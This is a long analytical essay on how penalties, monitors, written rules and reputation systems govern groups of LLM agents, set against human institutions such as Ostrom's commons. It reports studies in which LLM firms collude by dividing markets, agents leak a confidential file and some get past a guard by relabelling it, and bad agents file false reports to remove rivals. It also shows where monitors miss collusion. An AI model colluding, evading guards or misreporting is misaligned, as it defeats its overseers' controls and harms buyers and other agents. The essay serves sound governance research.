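Each of the three would prefer to leave the punishing to the other two, which economists call the second-order free-rider problem. The groups changed at random every round in some sessions, and people could never follow one person's contributions from round to round, so a selfish player had no reason to punish anyone. People punished anyway, and more heavily the further someone fell short of the others. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger. In the last round, between 53% and 75% of people contributed nothing when punishment was not possible, while 82.5% contributed everything when it was possible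 and groups stayed together.

Punishment doesn't always help cooperation, because people can punish the wrong people. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, describes a 2008 study by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, who found that in some societies people also punish those who contribute the most. One explanation is that free riders are taking revenge on the people who punished them.

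### When a penalty is large enough

A designer can't rely on software agents to get angry. But if the agents respond to payoffs, a short calculation shows how large a penalty has to be to deter them.

Suppose an agent earns π_N by keeping a rule and π_C by breaking it. If a breach brings a penalty S with probability p, breaking the rule earns π_C − pS on average. Keeping it pays at least as well when

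pS ≥ π_C − π_N

For a penalty to deter a breach, the chance of detection times the penalty has to be at least as large as the gain from the breach. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) use this condition in *Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets via Public Governance Graphs*, which reports the experiment described below. They compare the gain from one round with the chance of a penalty over a whole monitoring period. If that period lasts several rounds, the agent collects the gain in each one, so the penalty would have to be larger than their formula implies.

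The condition also assumes that only rule-breakers pay. If agents that keep the rule receive the same penalty with probability f, they earn π_N − fS, and the condition becomes

(p − f)S ≥ π_C − π_N

Suppose one of the publisher's contractors saves $40 by skipping the proofreading, and the reviewer catches this 40% of the time. Any penalty above $100 should deter the contractor. If the reviewer also penalises 20% of the contractors who did proofread, the penalty has to exceed $200. If it penalises 40% of them, no penalty is large enough, because contractors who proofread are penalised as often as those who skip it. Punishing cooperators therefore weakens the incentive to cooperate, even while the group spends more on enforcement.

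### Two firms and a ladder of fines

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested Pierucci and colleagues' framework of outside rules and penalties on two firms that sell the same two products. A language model runs each firm and decides every round how much of each product to make. Prices fall as total output rises, so the firms can raise them only by producing less.

The two firms can't talk, but they can collude by dividing the market, with each making one product and leaving the other to its rival. The experiment copies an earlier one by Lin and colleagues, where each unit cost a firm $40 for one product and $50 for the other, and the price was $100 minus half the total output. Those figures are enough to work out what a firm gains by colluding:

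| | Output of each firm | Price | Profit per firm per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 47 units of its cheaper product, 27 of the other | $63 | $1,444 |
| Market division | 60 units of its cheaper product | $70 | $1,800 |

The gain is therefore $356 a round for each firm.

Under the enforced rules, a monitoring program looked for four patterns in the public market data: firms changing output in the same direction at once, firms' outputs staying unusually close together, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. A second program moved offenders up a public scale of penalties, from a warning to fines and then to suspension, which forced the firm's output to zero for a few rounds. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A firm could regain good standing by behaving acceptably for several rounds.

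Under the deterrence condition, the lowest fine ($630 on a profit of $1,800) makes collusion unprofitable if a firm has to pay it in at least 56% of rounds, and the highest fine does so if a firm has to pay it in at least 20%.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this with a market that had no rules and one that had only a written ban. The ban prohibited coordinating output, specialising while leaving other products to competitors, and restricting output to raise prices. They ran each version 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, either with the same model in both firms or with two different ones. They scored collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe):

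| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

Enforcement lowered the average score for all six combinations of models. The ban lowered it for Grok, from 3.20 to 2.40, but the score for GPT-5 Mini rose from 2.93 to 3.60. With 15 runs per combination, that increase could be due to chance.

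The rules account for 78% of the variation among the 18 averages, the models for 12% and the interaction between the two for 10%. In Chupilkin's market experiment, the rules accounted for only 32%. The gap between the best and worst combinations was 0.80 points without rules, 1.20 with the ban and 0.54 with enforcement. Enforcement therefore passes all three tests of whether it works independently of the model, at least among these three models.

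It's less clear that the fines themselves caused the improvement, because firms under the enforced rules also received a notice every round listing what the monitor looked for, and those in trouble got advice, such as diversifying across products. Firms under the written ban got neither. A fourth version with the notices but no fines would have separated the effect of the information from that of the fines.

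The fines didn't prevent most firms from offending in the first place. Enforcement was necessary in 81 of the 90 runs, and runs averaged almost five fines each. The agents seem to have adjusted after warnings and fines instead of working out in advance that collusion wouldn't pay.

The score can also miss collusion. If each firm makes 30 units of each product, buyers still pay $70 and each firm earns $1,500, more than it would by competing. But the collusion score would be zero, because neither firm specialises or dominates a product. The monitor's check for unusually similar outputs might catch this. No run scored zero, so no pair of firms did exactly this throughout, but a partial move toward this split would still have lowered the score without helping buyers.

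### When the text was enough

Abdullah X's study, which covers 5,280 episodes in five experiments, gives a much more favourable picture of written rules. Its main experiment, where a planning agent could gain by sending a confidential file to another organisation, compared six arrangements, with 384 episodes each:

| | Episodes with a breach | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 332 |
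| Short written rule | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed charter prompt | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Guard that checks the file's current label | 22 | 358 |
| Guard that checks the original permission | 0 | 367 |

The detailed charter prompt did as well as the better guard and clearly beat the worse one. All 22 breaches under the worse guard came from the 96 episodes where the agent could change the file's label, for example by reformatting the file. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 and Mistral Small 4 for four. In a smaller test with stronger models and tempting cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rule in 25% of its episodes under the worse guard. No model in that test broke it under the charter prompt or the better guard.

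Both methods with no breaches could still fail occasionally. Zero in 384 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

The charter prompt led to zero breaches because the agents never attempted one, whereas the better guard blocked attempts in 51 episodes. An agent that never attempts a breach doesn't need a guard, but the publisher learns nothing about how it would behave under greater temptation. When a guard blocks attempts, the publisher can see from the record which agents and tasks need attention.

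The planning agent stayed in control after each refusal by the guard and could take up to six actions per episode. In 44 of the 51 episodes, it went on to finish the task within the rules, for example through an internal specialist. It didn't finish the task in the other seven.

The same freedom to try again was harmful under the worse guard. Of the 32 episodes with a blocked attempt, 22 ended safely, and eight ended in a breach because the agent found a way past the guard. A second chance is useful if the guard checks a reliable record, but otherwise it gives the agent another chance to find the loophole.

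### Why the written rules worked in one study and not the other

The temptation was weaker in Abdullah X's experiment. The forbidden route earned 10 points, 11% more than the 9 an agent could earn by asking for approval to use the same outside specialist. In the market experiment, dividing the market was worth 25% more than competing, and nobody could grant permission for it. Agents given no rule took the forbidden route in only 12% of episodes, while half of the ungoverned markets ended in severe collusion, so the charter prompt had less misconduct to prevent. That can't be the whole explanation, because the charter prompt reduced breaches from 40% to zero in the test with stronger models and tempting cases.

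The wording of the rule probably matters a great deal. The charter prompt listed excuses an agent might use (that the outside specialist is better, or that a summary no longer counts as the original) and described what to do instead. The short rule did neither, and agents broke it 27 times. The market ban is closer to the short rule. It forbids specialising without defining how much is too much, even though each firm has one product that is cheaper for it to make. It also tells firms to maximise their own profit.

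Giving agents more text doesn't always help. Agents that received the detailed rule and the file's original permission broke the rule seven times. In another of Abdullah X's experiments, four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity, and the software capped each request at 30. Among agents that needed less than 30 and were trying to maximise the total benefit, telling them about the cap raised the number asking for exactly 30 from 2 to 16 out of 256. Adding an instruction to request only what the task needed reduced that number to zero.

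The experiments also differed in length. The planning agent had at most six actions, and a breach was a single recognisable act. The firms saw up to 30 rounds of past results and kept notes on which strategies earned the most. They could gradually end up dividing the market by repeating whatever had paid well, without making a decision that looked like breaking a rule.

The difference in models is a less convincing explanation. The market experiment used models capable of extended reasoning, whereas Abdullah X turned DeepSeek's reasoning mode off. More reasoning might help an agent find a profitable way around a ban, but the two studies can't show this because their tasks differed too. A direct test would run the same models on both tasks and vary how much an agent gains by breaking the rule.

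A detailed written rule is a reasonable choice for the publisher when breaking it brings little gain and the permitted alternative is almost as good. The publisher would be unwise to rely on a written rule alone to stop contractors from keeping their prices high month after month.

### Agents that punish one another

Monitoring software isn't always available, and many designs rely on agents to discipline one another. Much of the research on this approach grew out of GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024 to study whether language-model agents sharing a resource would cooperate or exhaust it. Researchers have since moved from documenting failures of cooperation to testing ways to prevent them.

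In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents choose each round between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Assigning a reward or punishment cost the agent a token. The results depended heavily on the model, even though the institution was the same for all of them. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) reports that conventional models contributed 69–94%, while reasoning models in OpenAI's o1 and o3 series contributed only 27–63% and explicitly reasoned that they should free ride.

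Teo repeated the human punishment experiment with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The option to punish raised last-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20 in the human data, but lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens with the models. Three of the six sizes punished high contributors more than low ones, while the largest mostly punished low contributors.

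Revenge doesn't explain this, because agents that were punished in one round were hardly more likely to punish in the next. For those three sizes, f was larger than p, so under the deterrence condition a heavier penalty would have made cooperation even less attractive. These are small models by current standards, and the pattern reversed in the largest, which suggests that stronger models might choose their targets better.

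Ng and Shen compared eight arrangements in a market of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents. Each agent produced one of three goods and needed the other two, and an agent could accept a trade and then keep both sides' goods. After round 50, the researchers gradually added up to 16 saboteurs, simple programs that always cheated. These are the average total earnings of the honest agents:

| | Rounds 1–50 (no saboteurs) | All 200 rounds |
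|---|---|---|
| Mediator: software completes both sides of a trade | 359 | 1,556 |
| Agents can cut links to cheats and form new ones | 339 | 1,352 |
| Monitor with warnings, fines and suspensions | 318 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a judge, for a fee | 206 | 852 |
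| Agents pay to punish one another | 189 | 685 |

Four of the seven mechanisms did worse than having no mechanism. The agents had a record of how each partner had behaved and could refuse to trade with a cheat, so the version with only communication already had informal enforcement.

Groups whose agents could pay to punish one another did worst. Ng and Shen attribute this to second-order free riding, in which each agent leaves the punishment to others, but that can't be the full explanation. If nobody had punished anyone, earnings should have been about the same as with communication only, but they were 41% lower in the first 50 rounds, before any saboteurs had arrived. The agents may have been punishing one another for no good reason, which would be expensive because each unit spent on punishment destroyed three more.

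The monitor with fines is adapted from the ladder that worked well against collusion, but here it raised earnings by only 7%. The saboteurs always cheated regardless of fines, so only suspension could stop them, and it lasted just three rounds. The mediator was more effective because it made cheating impossible in any trade that both sides entrusted to it. Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so the order of the middle five could easily change if the test were repeated.

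### False reports

Agents could also report breaches and leave the penalty to someone else. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied what happens when some of the agents making reports are dishonest. Their agents competed to market products on social media, to provide the more popular chatbot, or to catch fish from a shared lake in a scenario adapted from GovSim. Half of each population were bad agents, which Ye and Steinhardt made either by training a model further on unrelated bad material, such as harmful medical advice and insecure code, or by prompting it to win at all costs.

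The simplest system immediately removed any agent named in a report. Bad agents used this to eliminate competitors, even though their extra training had nothing to do with reporting. With these trained agents, the marketing and chatbot systems removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the trained bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this was also self-interest, because overfishing by others reduced the bad agents' own catch.

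They then compared five systems across twelve combinations of setting and type of bad agent. A score of 1 means that a system did no better than removing agents at random:

| | What happens after a report | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The system removes the reported agent | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | A small model checks the report first | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | As above, but an invalid report removes the reporter | 0.72 | 6.83 |
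| RepVote | Reports count according to the reporter's record | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | As above, with growing penalties for false reports | 1.77 | 4.47 |

RepVote calculates an agent's reliability from its numbers of valid reports v and false reports f:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3. The system adds up the reliability of everyone who has reported an agent and runs a check once the total reaches 2/3, so one report from a new agent is enough.

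The weakness is that an agent can mix true and false reports and keep a good record. With four of each, its reliability is 6/11, or 55%. EscRepVote counts the first false report k times, the second 2k times, the third 3k times and so on. If k is 3, four false reports count as 30, and the agent's reliability falls to 6/37, or 16%. Five reports from such agents would then be needed to trigger a single check.

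EscRepVote had the lowest peak performance of the four systems that check reports, but by far the best worst-case performance. This makes it attractive for a marketplace whose operators don't know what kind of agents will join. Backfire did very well against agents instructed to abuse the system, but it removed good agents for honest mistakes and did worse than chance in one setting.

The twelve combinations varied the agents' training and prompts, but all the agents ran on the same base model, so the results don't show whether the ranking would hold with other models. Ye and Steinhardt measured which agents the system removed, but not whether the threat of removal made the remaining ones behave better.

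### Rules that agents have a reason to follow

A rule needs little enforcement if following it is already in each agent's interest. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (ICML 2026), Kumar, Saito and colleagues used a program to search for the written rules that worked best. Six agents on a small grid gathered materials for two team projects over 40 turns. Every ten turns, the simulation eliminated the agent that had contributed least. Agents could attack or steal from one another, and breaking a rule carried no penalty.

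A language model proposed changes to the rules, the simulation tested them, and the best versions survived into the next of 30 rounds. The stability score was

S = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

with each part between 0 and 1 and a minimum total of 0. Since four of the six agents always had to go, the highest possible score was 0.6.

| Rules | Score | Productivity | Share of actions spent communicating and sharing |
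|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage opponents and hoard | 0 | 26% | 10% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 62% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 for this game | 0.332 | 51% | 55% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 1% |

The evolved rules are short, practical and ranked by priority. The first is to deposit needed materials immediately. Others cover when to gather, where to go next and when a message is worth sending. Sending a message used up a turn, and agents instructed to be helpful and honest spent most of their turns on messages. Kumar and colleagues conclude that specific rules coordinate a group better than general principles because they let agents predict what the others will do.

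The comparison favours the evolved rules because the search tuned them to this game, while the three general principles were not written for it. The rules from Claude Opus 4.5 are a fairer comparison because it wrote them with information about how the game worked, but it had only one attempt and could not test them.

The agents' own interests also explain part of the success. Depositing materials quickly helps the team but also protects the agent from elimination, so even a selfish agent would have good reason to follow the first rule. The bans on violence are a harder test, because killing a rival could help an agent survive. Agents under the "harmless" rule and under the evolved rules never attacked or stole. The Claude-written rules allowed aggression when it was necessary for survival, and 0.6% of actions under them were aggressive.

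All of these agents ran on one model, GPT-OSS-120B, which followed its rules very closely, even when they told it to sabotage opponents. In those runs, the agents wiped one another out. A model that ignored its instructions more often would probably still deposit materials promptly, since that helps it survive, but it might not obey the ban on violence without enforcement.

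## What evidence from human institutions can support

Designers of agent societies borrow many of their rules from human societies. For example, warnings that escalate to fines and then suspension resemble a practice that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented in farming and fishing communities. Some human institutions have lasted for centuries, far longer than any simulation. But they govern people, who can't copy themselves and usually have something to lose.

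### Cows on a Swiss mountain

*Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) studies communities that share a resource they could use up, such as a pasture or an irrigation system. Ostrom looked for communities that had written and monitored their own rules and had lasted. The youngest set of rules in her main cases was over 100 years old and the oldest over 1,000. Until the 1980s, many scholars had assumed that users couldn't organise to protect a shared resource themselves, and had recommended government control or private ownership.

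One case is Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people. The villagers own their fields privately but share the summer pasture. Under a rule from 1517, no citizen may send more cows to the pasture than he can feed over the winter. A local official fines anyone who exceeds the limit and keeps half of each fine. Checking takes little extra effort because someone has to count the cows anyway to work out each family's share of the cheese. Outsiders who buy land in the village don't automatically gain a right to the pasture, and the villagers vote on the statutes.

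Fines in the communities Ostrom studied were rarely more than a small fraction of what people could gain by breaking the rules. A Spanish farmer who stole water in a dry season, for example, might save a whole year's crop. If the expected penalty had to match the gain to deter people, they should have broken these rules constantly, yet most complied. Ostrom argues that commitment and monitoring support each other, because people keep a rule as long as others do, and they find out whether others do by watching their neighbours. Small fines might therefore fail in a group whose members care only about the fine.

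### The eight principles in 77 cases

The specific rules differed from place to place, so Ostrom summarised what the lasting communities had in common as eight general principles. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 later studies relevant to the principles and scored each study's support for them from 1 to 5. The average was 3.73, a little below "moderately supportive".

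They also coded 77 individual cases, recording whether the community had managed its resource successfully and which principles it met. For this they split three of the principles in two. The percentages below, calculated from their counts, show how often communities succeeded with and without each one:

| Principle | With it | Without it | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It is clear who may use the resource | 79% | 8% | 63 |
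| The resource has clear boundaries | 71% | 36% | 42 |
| 2. The rules of use suit local conditions | 80% | 0% | 30 |
| Members' benefits match what they put in | 92% | 10% | 22 |
| 3. Most people affected by the rules can help change them | 74% | 27% | 49 |
| 4. Monitors watch the resource and its users | 76% | 14% | 63 |
| The monitors are users or answer to them | 96% | 20% | 38 |
| 5. Penalties depend on how serious a breach is | 65% | 25% | 36 |
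| 6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 76% | 25% | 42 |
| 7. Outside authorities let members make their own rules | 68% | 30% | 51 |
| 8. Small groups belong to larger organisations | 68% | 36% | 51 |

Communities did better with each of these features. Monitor accountability stands out, since 27 of the 28 communities that had it succeeded. Graduated penalties, which agent designers have copied, were less strongly associated with success than most of the other features.

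These are associations, and the cause can run the other way. One study in the review covered 95 community forests in India and found that forests with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards when a forest was already in trouble. Many case reports also didn't mention every principle, which is why the number of cases varies so much. Researchers may be more likely to mention monitors when explaining a success than when describing a failure. Because Cox and colleagues tested each principle separately, their results can't show whether a community that meets seven principles would suffer from lacking the eighth. They recommend treating the principles as raising the odds of success, not guaranteeing it.

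The review gives some support to two of the views about agent societies. A few general features were associated with success in forests, fisheries and irrigation systems run by very different people, which favors the view that puts rules first. But one of those features is that the rules suit local conditions, so there is no reason to expect Törbel's cow limit to have the same result if copied into a fishery.

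### Tying a king's hands

Ostrom's villagers made rules for one another, whereas North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, ask what makes a ruler keep his own promises. The early Stuart kings of England obtained most of their loans by threat. In 1604–05, the Crown borrowed £111,891, nominally for one year, and still owed £20,363 of it in December 1609.

A ruler might repay just to be able to borrow again. Suppose he owes £100, and a good reputation is worth £15 to him in every future year. If he values each year's money at a fraction δ of the previous year's, his reputation is worth

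15δ / (1 − δ)

When δ is 0.9, his reputation is worth £135, so he repays. But if a war threatens his throne and δ falls to 0.5, his reputation is worth only £15, so he keeps the £100. North and Weingast argue that war makes reputation fail in this way, and that institutions are needed where it does.

After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its agreements, and judges became independent of the king. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years. North and Weingast take this as evidence that lenders now trusted the government to repay.

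The revolution also replaced the king, James II, so the rules and the person in charge changed together. A war with France that began in 1689 gave the government far more reason to borrow. The pattern continued well into the next century under other monarchs, which supports North and Weingast's case. Their argument also fits Jones and Olken's finding that individual leaders mattered more where they faced fewer constraints. But this is one country's history, and North and Weingast acknowledge that they leave out much of its religious and economic background.

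In agent societies, the argument applies mainly to whoever runs them. If the publisher could cut contractors' fees after work had started, the contractors would have little reason to trust a promise not to. A payment system that the publisher couldn't change alone would make the promise more believable.

### A judge with no power to seize anything

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, consider medieval merchants who traded at fairs, often with strangers. No court could easily reach a merchant who delivered poor goods and then went home.

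In their model, two honest traders each earn 1. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, and the partner loses β. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Anyone who cheats can expect the next honest trader he meets to cheat him in return. If δ is now the value of the next trade relative to this one, honesty pays when

δ ≥ (α − 1) / (1 + β)

Suppose an honest trade earns each side $10, while cheating earns the cheat $20 and costs the victim $10. Cheating gains a trader an extra $10 now, but at the next trade he loses $10 instead of earning $10. So he stays honest if the next trade matters to him at least half as much as this one. A cheat finds it worthwhile to accept his punishment and regain his good name if δ ≥ β / (1 + β), where δ is the weight he gives the next trade relative to this one and β is the victim's loss divided by the profit from an honest trade. With these figures, that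 threshold is also one half.

This works only if merchants know what strangers have done, and finding out is expensive in a large community. The model therefore adds a judge. Merchants ask the judge about a partner's past conduct, and those who don't ask can't bring a dispute later. The judge has almost no power over a merchant who has gone home, but a merchant who ignores a judgment loses future business. The system works if asking questions, giving evidence and settling disputes cost little compared with the profits from trade.

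The history behind the model is uncertain. In *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) found that public authorities enforced contracts at the most famous of these fairs. According to Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, some research also casts doubt on whether the merchants' law ever existed as a legal code. The model shows that private record-keeping can support honest trade under certain assumptions, but the fairs may not be an example of this.

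### Did good institutions make countries rich?

Countries with secure property rights tend to be rich, but rich countries can also afford better courts. To test whether institutions cause wealth, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001), in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, used the death rate of early European settlers in 64 former colonies. They needed a factor that had shaped institutions long ago and had no other influence on income today.

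Where few settlers died, they argue, Europeans moved in large numbers and built institutions that protected property. Where disease killed many, the colonisers set up institutions to extract wealth. These differences often outlasted independence. The method then estimates the effect of institutions as

(difference in income associated with mortality) / (difference in institutions associated with mortality)

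Their main estimate implies that one extra point of protection against expropriation, on a ten-point scale, multiplies a country's income by about 2.6.

In a published comment, Albouy (2012) objected to the data. For 36 of the 64 countries, Acemoglu and colleagues had used death rates from other countries, and they had combined figures for soldiers on campaign with those for labourers and bishops. When Albouy adjusted for these problems, the link between mortality and institutions became too weak to give reliable estimates. Acemoglu and colleagues replied that he had thrown out more than half of the sample, and that their result held up if they limited the influence of extreme death rates.

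Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues raise an objection in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004) that better data wouldn't answer. Settlers brought their education and skills along with their laws, so low settler mortality could have made a country rich through either. They argue that people's knowledge and skills (human capital) are the more basic cause. In their account, poor countries often start to grow under dictators who choose good policies, and improve their political institutions afterwards.

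A model's capability, like human capital, can make it hard to tell whether rules cause good results. Suppose a survey found that companies with strict review rules had more reliable agents. Those companies might also pay for the best models, so the publisher couldn't tell from the survey whether to copy their rules.

Human and AI agent societies are otherwise quite different. A researcher can give the same model two sets of rules and compare the results, but nobody can rerun a country's history with different laws. People acquire skills slowly, partly through institutions such as schools, whereas a model has most of its abilities before it joins a society. The publisher can also replace the model in an afternoon.

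### Ostrom's principles as software

Computer scientists were building institutions for software agents long before language models could act as agents. In the early 2000s, Esteva and colleagues developed ISLANDER, a formal language for describing "electronic institutions", and AMELI, software that runs the institutions described in that language.

In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis turned six of Ostrom's principles into formal rules and tested them in a simulation. It had 100 members who were allowed to draw on a shared resource and 20 outsiders who were not, though half of the outsiders took from it anyway. The resource refilled at varying rates. The researchers ran each set-up 100 times, for up to 500 rounds per run.

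In the easier version, every member obeyed the rules. In the harder one, half of the members could take up to 20% more than their allocation, and others made honest mistakes. The last column shows how much the agents obtained over the whole run, as a share of the maximum possible:

| Members | Principles in force | How long the resource lasted | Obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comply | Boundaries | About 140 rounds | 30% |
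| All comply | + allocation rules | More than twice as long in a fifth of runs | 39% |
| All comply | + members choose the allocation rule | All 500 rounds | 99.5% |
| Half comply | The same three | Under 140 rounds in four fifths of runs, just over 300 in the rest | 38% |
| Half comply | + monitoring, with expulsion | Ran out in very few runs | 50% |
| Half comply | + graduated penalties | Never ran out | 77% |
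| Half comply | + appeals | Ran out in very few runs | 79% |

Letting members choose the allocation rule seems to have made a large difference, but this may be due more to the speed of their decisions than to their participation. The members voted every round on whether to ration the resource, while the outside authority reconsidered only every 50 rounds. An outside authority that reacted as quickly might have done just as well.

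Monitoring with expulsion saved the resource but removed far more members than the 50 set to disobey, because it also punished honest mistakes. Graduated penalties kept many more members in the group. This is a better argument for them than deterrence alone, and it matters to the publisher if its reviewer sometimes blames the wrong contractor.

Pitt and colleagues conclude that the six principles are necessary and sufficient for an institution to last. Their own tests of monitoring contradict this. The monitor checked either 1% or 10% of members per round, at a cost of 50 units of the resource for each check. With honest mistakes switched off, the agents obtained these shares of the maximum:

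| | No monitoring of members | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members comply | 99% | 91% | 20% |
| Half comply | 30% | 37% | 65% |

A high level of monitoring used up so much of the resource that it ran out in every run when everyone complied, but the same level was the best of the three when half the members broke the rules. The interaction between the members' behaviour and the level of monitoring explains about 70% of the variation in this table, a larger share than in any of the language-model experiments so far. This is one of the clearest results in favour of matching the structure to the population.

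The simulation also made enforcement easier than it would be in practice. The monitor always saw correctly what an agent had taken, and an expelled agent could never rejoin. Agents could become more obedient after a penalty because the researchers had programmed them to, but language-model agents might not behave that way.

### Governments, thieves and protection

*Toward Simulating Networked Societies with Formal Institutions Using AI Agents* (Richards, Cowser and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents a richer model. Each of 20 members gets tokens every round and can keep them, give them to others or use them to steal. Institutions join the game as extra players with scripted rules for collecting fees, punishing thieves and sharing out wealth. The members follow an algorithm fitted to how people play the game, so despite the title, the study isn't direct evidence about language models.

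The researchers used a search program to design governments for different societies. For a government that gave equal weight to wealth and equality, the best share of society's wealth for it to control was 3% when members started equal, 30.5% when four of the 20 were coordinated thieves, and 24.5% when members started very unequal. As in Pitt and colleagues' simulation, strong enforcement was worthwhile mainly when some members were troublemakers.

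In other runs, members could choose between two institutions or join neither. In one pair, the institutions differed only in that one attacked non-members without cause. The aggressive institution attracted 87% of members. Once nearly everyone had joined, it had few people left to attack. Wealth grew about 72-fold over the run, compared with 44-fold in a society without institutions. This was the fastest growth in any of the six set-ups, but inequality still rose.

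The members had joined because staying out was dangerous. An operator that looked only at membership and growth might mistake the aggressive institution for a well-designed one. It failed to become powerful when another institution was already established and could defend its members, so the order in which institutions appear may matter as much as their rules.

Very different models can produce the same output, so Richards and colleagues use theirs to examine theories about society and don't claim to have proved any.

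*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) works from theory, without simulations. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons argued that every lasting society has to secure resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Ruan divides each of these tasks into four to derive sixteen institutions that an internet-wide society of agents should have. Ruan then divides the institutions into 64 yes-or-no items, and finds at most 19% of them in OpenClaw, a large open ecosystem of AI agents.

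Ruan calls this a design specification, not a prediction of behaviour, and accepts that deceptive agents may treat institutions as obstacles to get around. The list could help a designer notice something missing, such as a way to settle disputes. But the audit doesn't compare OpenClaw with a society that has more of the 64 items, so it is no evidence that adding them would make OpenClaw more stable.

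### Where agents differ from villagers and merchants

For AI agents, Ostrom's third principle, that members can help change the rules, needs a limit on who counts as a member, such as one vote per owner. A villager in Törbel has only one vote, but without a limit the owner of an agent could start a thousand copies and win every election. Copying also has an advantage, because if one copy cheats, its record is evidence about the others. Merchants' judges had no such evidence, though it is imperfect because copies with different instructions can behave differently.

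Shared training affects who should monitor. In Cox and colleagues' review, success was associated with monitors who used the resource or answered to its users, and who therefore lost out if they let a neighbour cheat. Two agents on the same model may have no such stake, and they may also overlook the same breach, so making the monitors members of the group isn't enough to reproduce what worked in the villages.

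Easily replaced identities are a more serious problem for reputation. Net fishermen in the Turkish port of Alanya draw lots for named fishing sites every September, then each moves one site along per day. According to SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, the agreement isn't legally binding, and fishermen enforce it through social pressure and exclusion from later lotteries. A fisherman has to know the sites to take part, and he learns them from family, friends or work on a crew, so someone who has been excluded can hardly return the next week under a new identity.

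An AI agent might be able to do exactly that. If a cheat has a probability q of returning under a clean name, the condition for honest trade in Milgrom and colleagues' model becomes

δ(1 − q)(1 + β) ≥ α − 1

With the earlier figures and δ at 0.9, cheating is profitable when q is above 44%. If the agent can always return, a new name would have to cost it at least $11 to offset the $10 it gains by cheating. A marketplace could charge that as an entry fee, or tie each agent to an owner whose identity it has checked.

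Memory resets are easier to deal with. A warning has no effect on an agent that has forgotten it, and escalating penalties depend on the offender learning from earlier ones. But an institution can keep the record itself, as the merchants' judge and Marsden and colleagues' ledger did, and show it to the agent before each decision.

The hardest question is whether a sanction deprives the agent of anything it needs or values. A fine in Törbel takes money from someone who has other uses for it, and exclusion from the lottery in Alanya threatens a fisherman's living. A language model doesn't need money to live. It may respond to a fine because its instructions tell it to maximise profit, or because it has learned from human writing that fines are bad, and either response could disappear when the model is replaced. Suspension is more dependable because it stops the agent from acting, however the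 agent responds to penalties.

A fine also works if it reaches the agent's owner. The publisher's contractors belong to people or companies that can lose deposits and customers, and can't easily change their names. These owners can respond by giving the agent better instructions or replacing it. The historical evidence probably applies better to them than to their agents, because it is about similar people and organisations. It is much less useful for a society like the simulated towns, where one company owns every agent and a fine only moves credits between its own accounts.

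## Whether simulation results hold in deployed agent groups

Suppose a review gate halves the errors in a simulated group of translation agents. A publisher can expect a similar reduction in its real group only if the real agents make the same kinds of mistake, have no incentive to misbehave that the simulation left out, and still respond to the gate in the same way after months of working with it. The researchers must also have counted the errors correctly.

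### What the simulations leave out

Researchers scripted parts of many of these simulations. Ng and Shen's saboteurs cheated in every trade whatever happened to them, but a real fraudster who kept losing money would try something else. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents' decisions in game-like tests may not carry over to other situations, and suggests a "safety factor" to allow for this. If 2% of payments go wrong in the simulation and the publisher picks a factor of 5, it should plan for 10%.

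When a simulation produces no failures, multiplying its failure rate by the factor still gives zero. A more cautious estimate would start from the highest rate that the results can't rule out. For Abdullah X's charter prompt, which had no breaches, that rate is about 1%, so a factor of 5 would give 5%. Neither calculation covers failures that the simulation could not produce.

Language-model judges can also miscount deceptive messages. Outside the Claude town, the *Emergence World* classifier flagged 52 messages as deceptive. The towns' records confirmed 21 of these flags and disproved 14, and the other 17 were impossible to check. Some of the flagged messages were truthful reports of a theft or a fire. The classifier falsely flagged no messages in the Claude town, but half of its flags in the Grok town were false, so a judge's errors can distort comparisons between models as well as the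 total.

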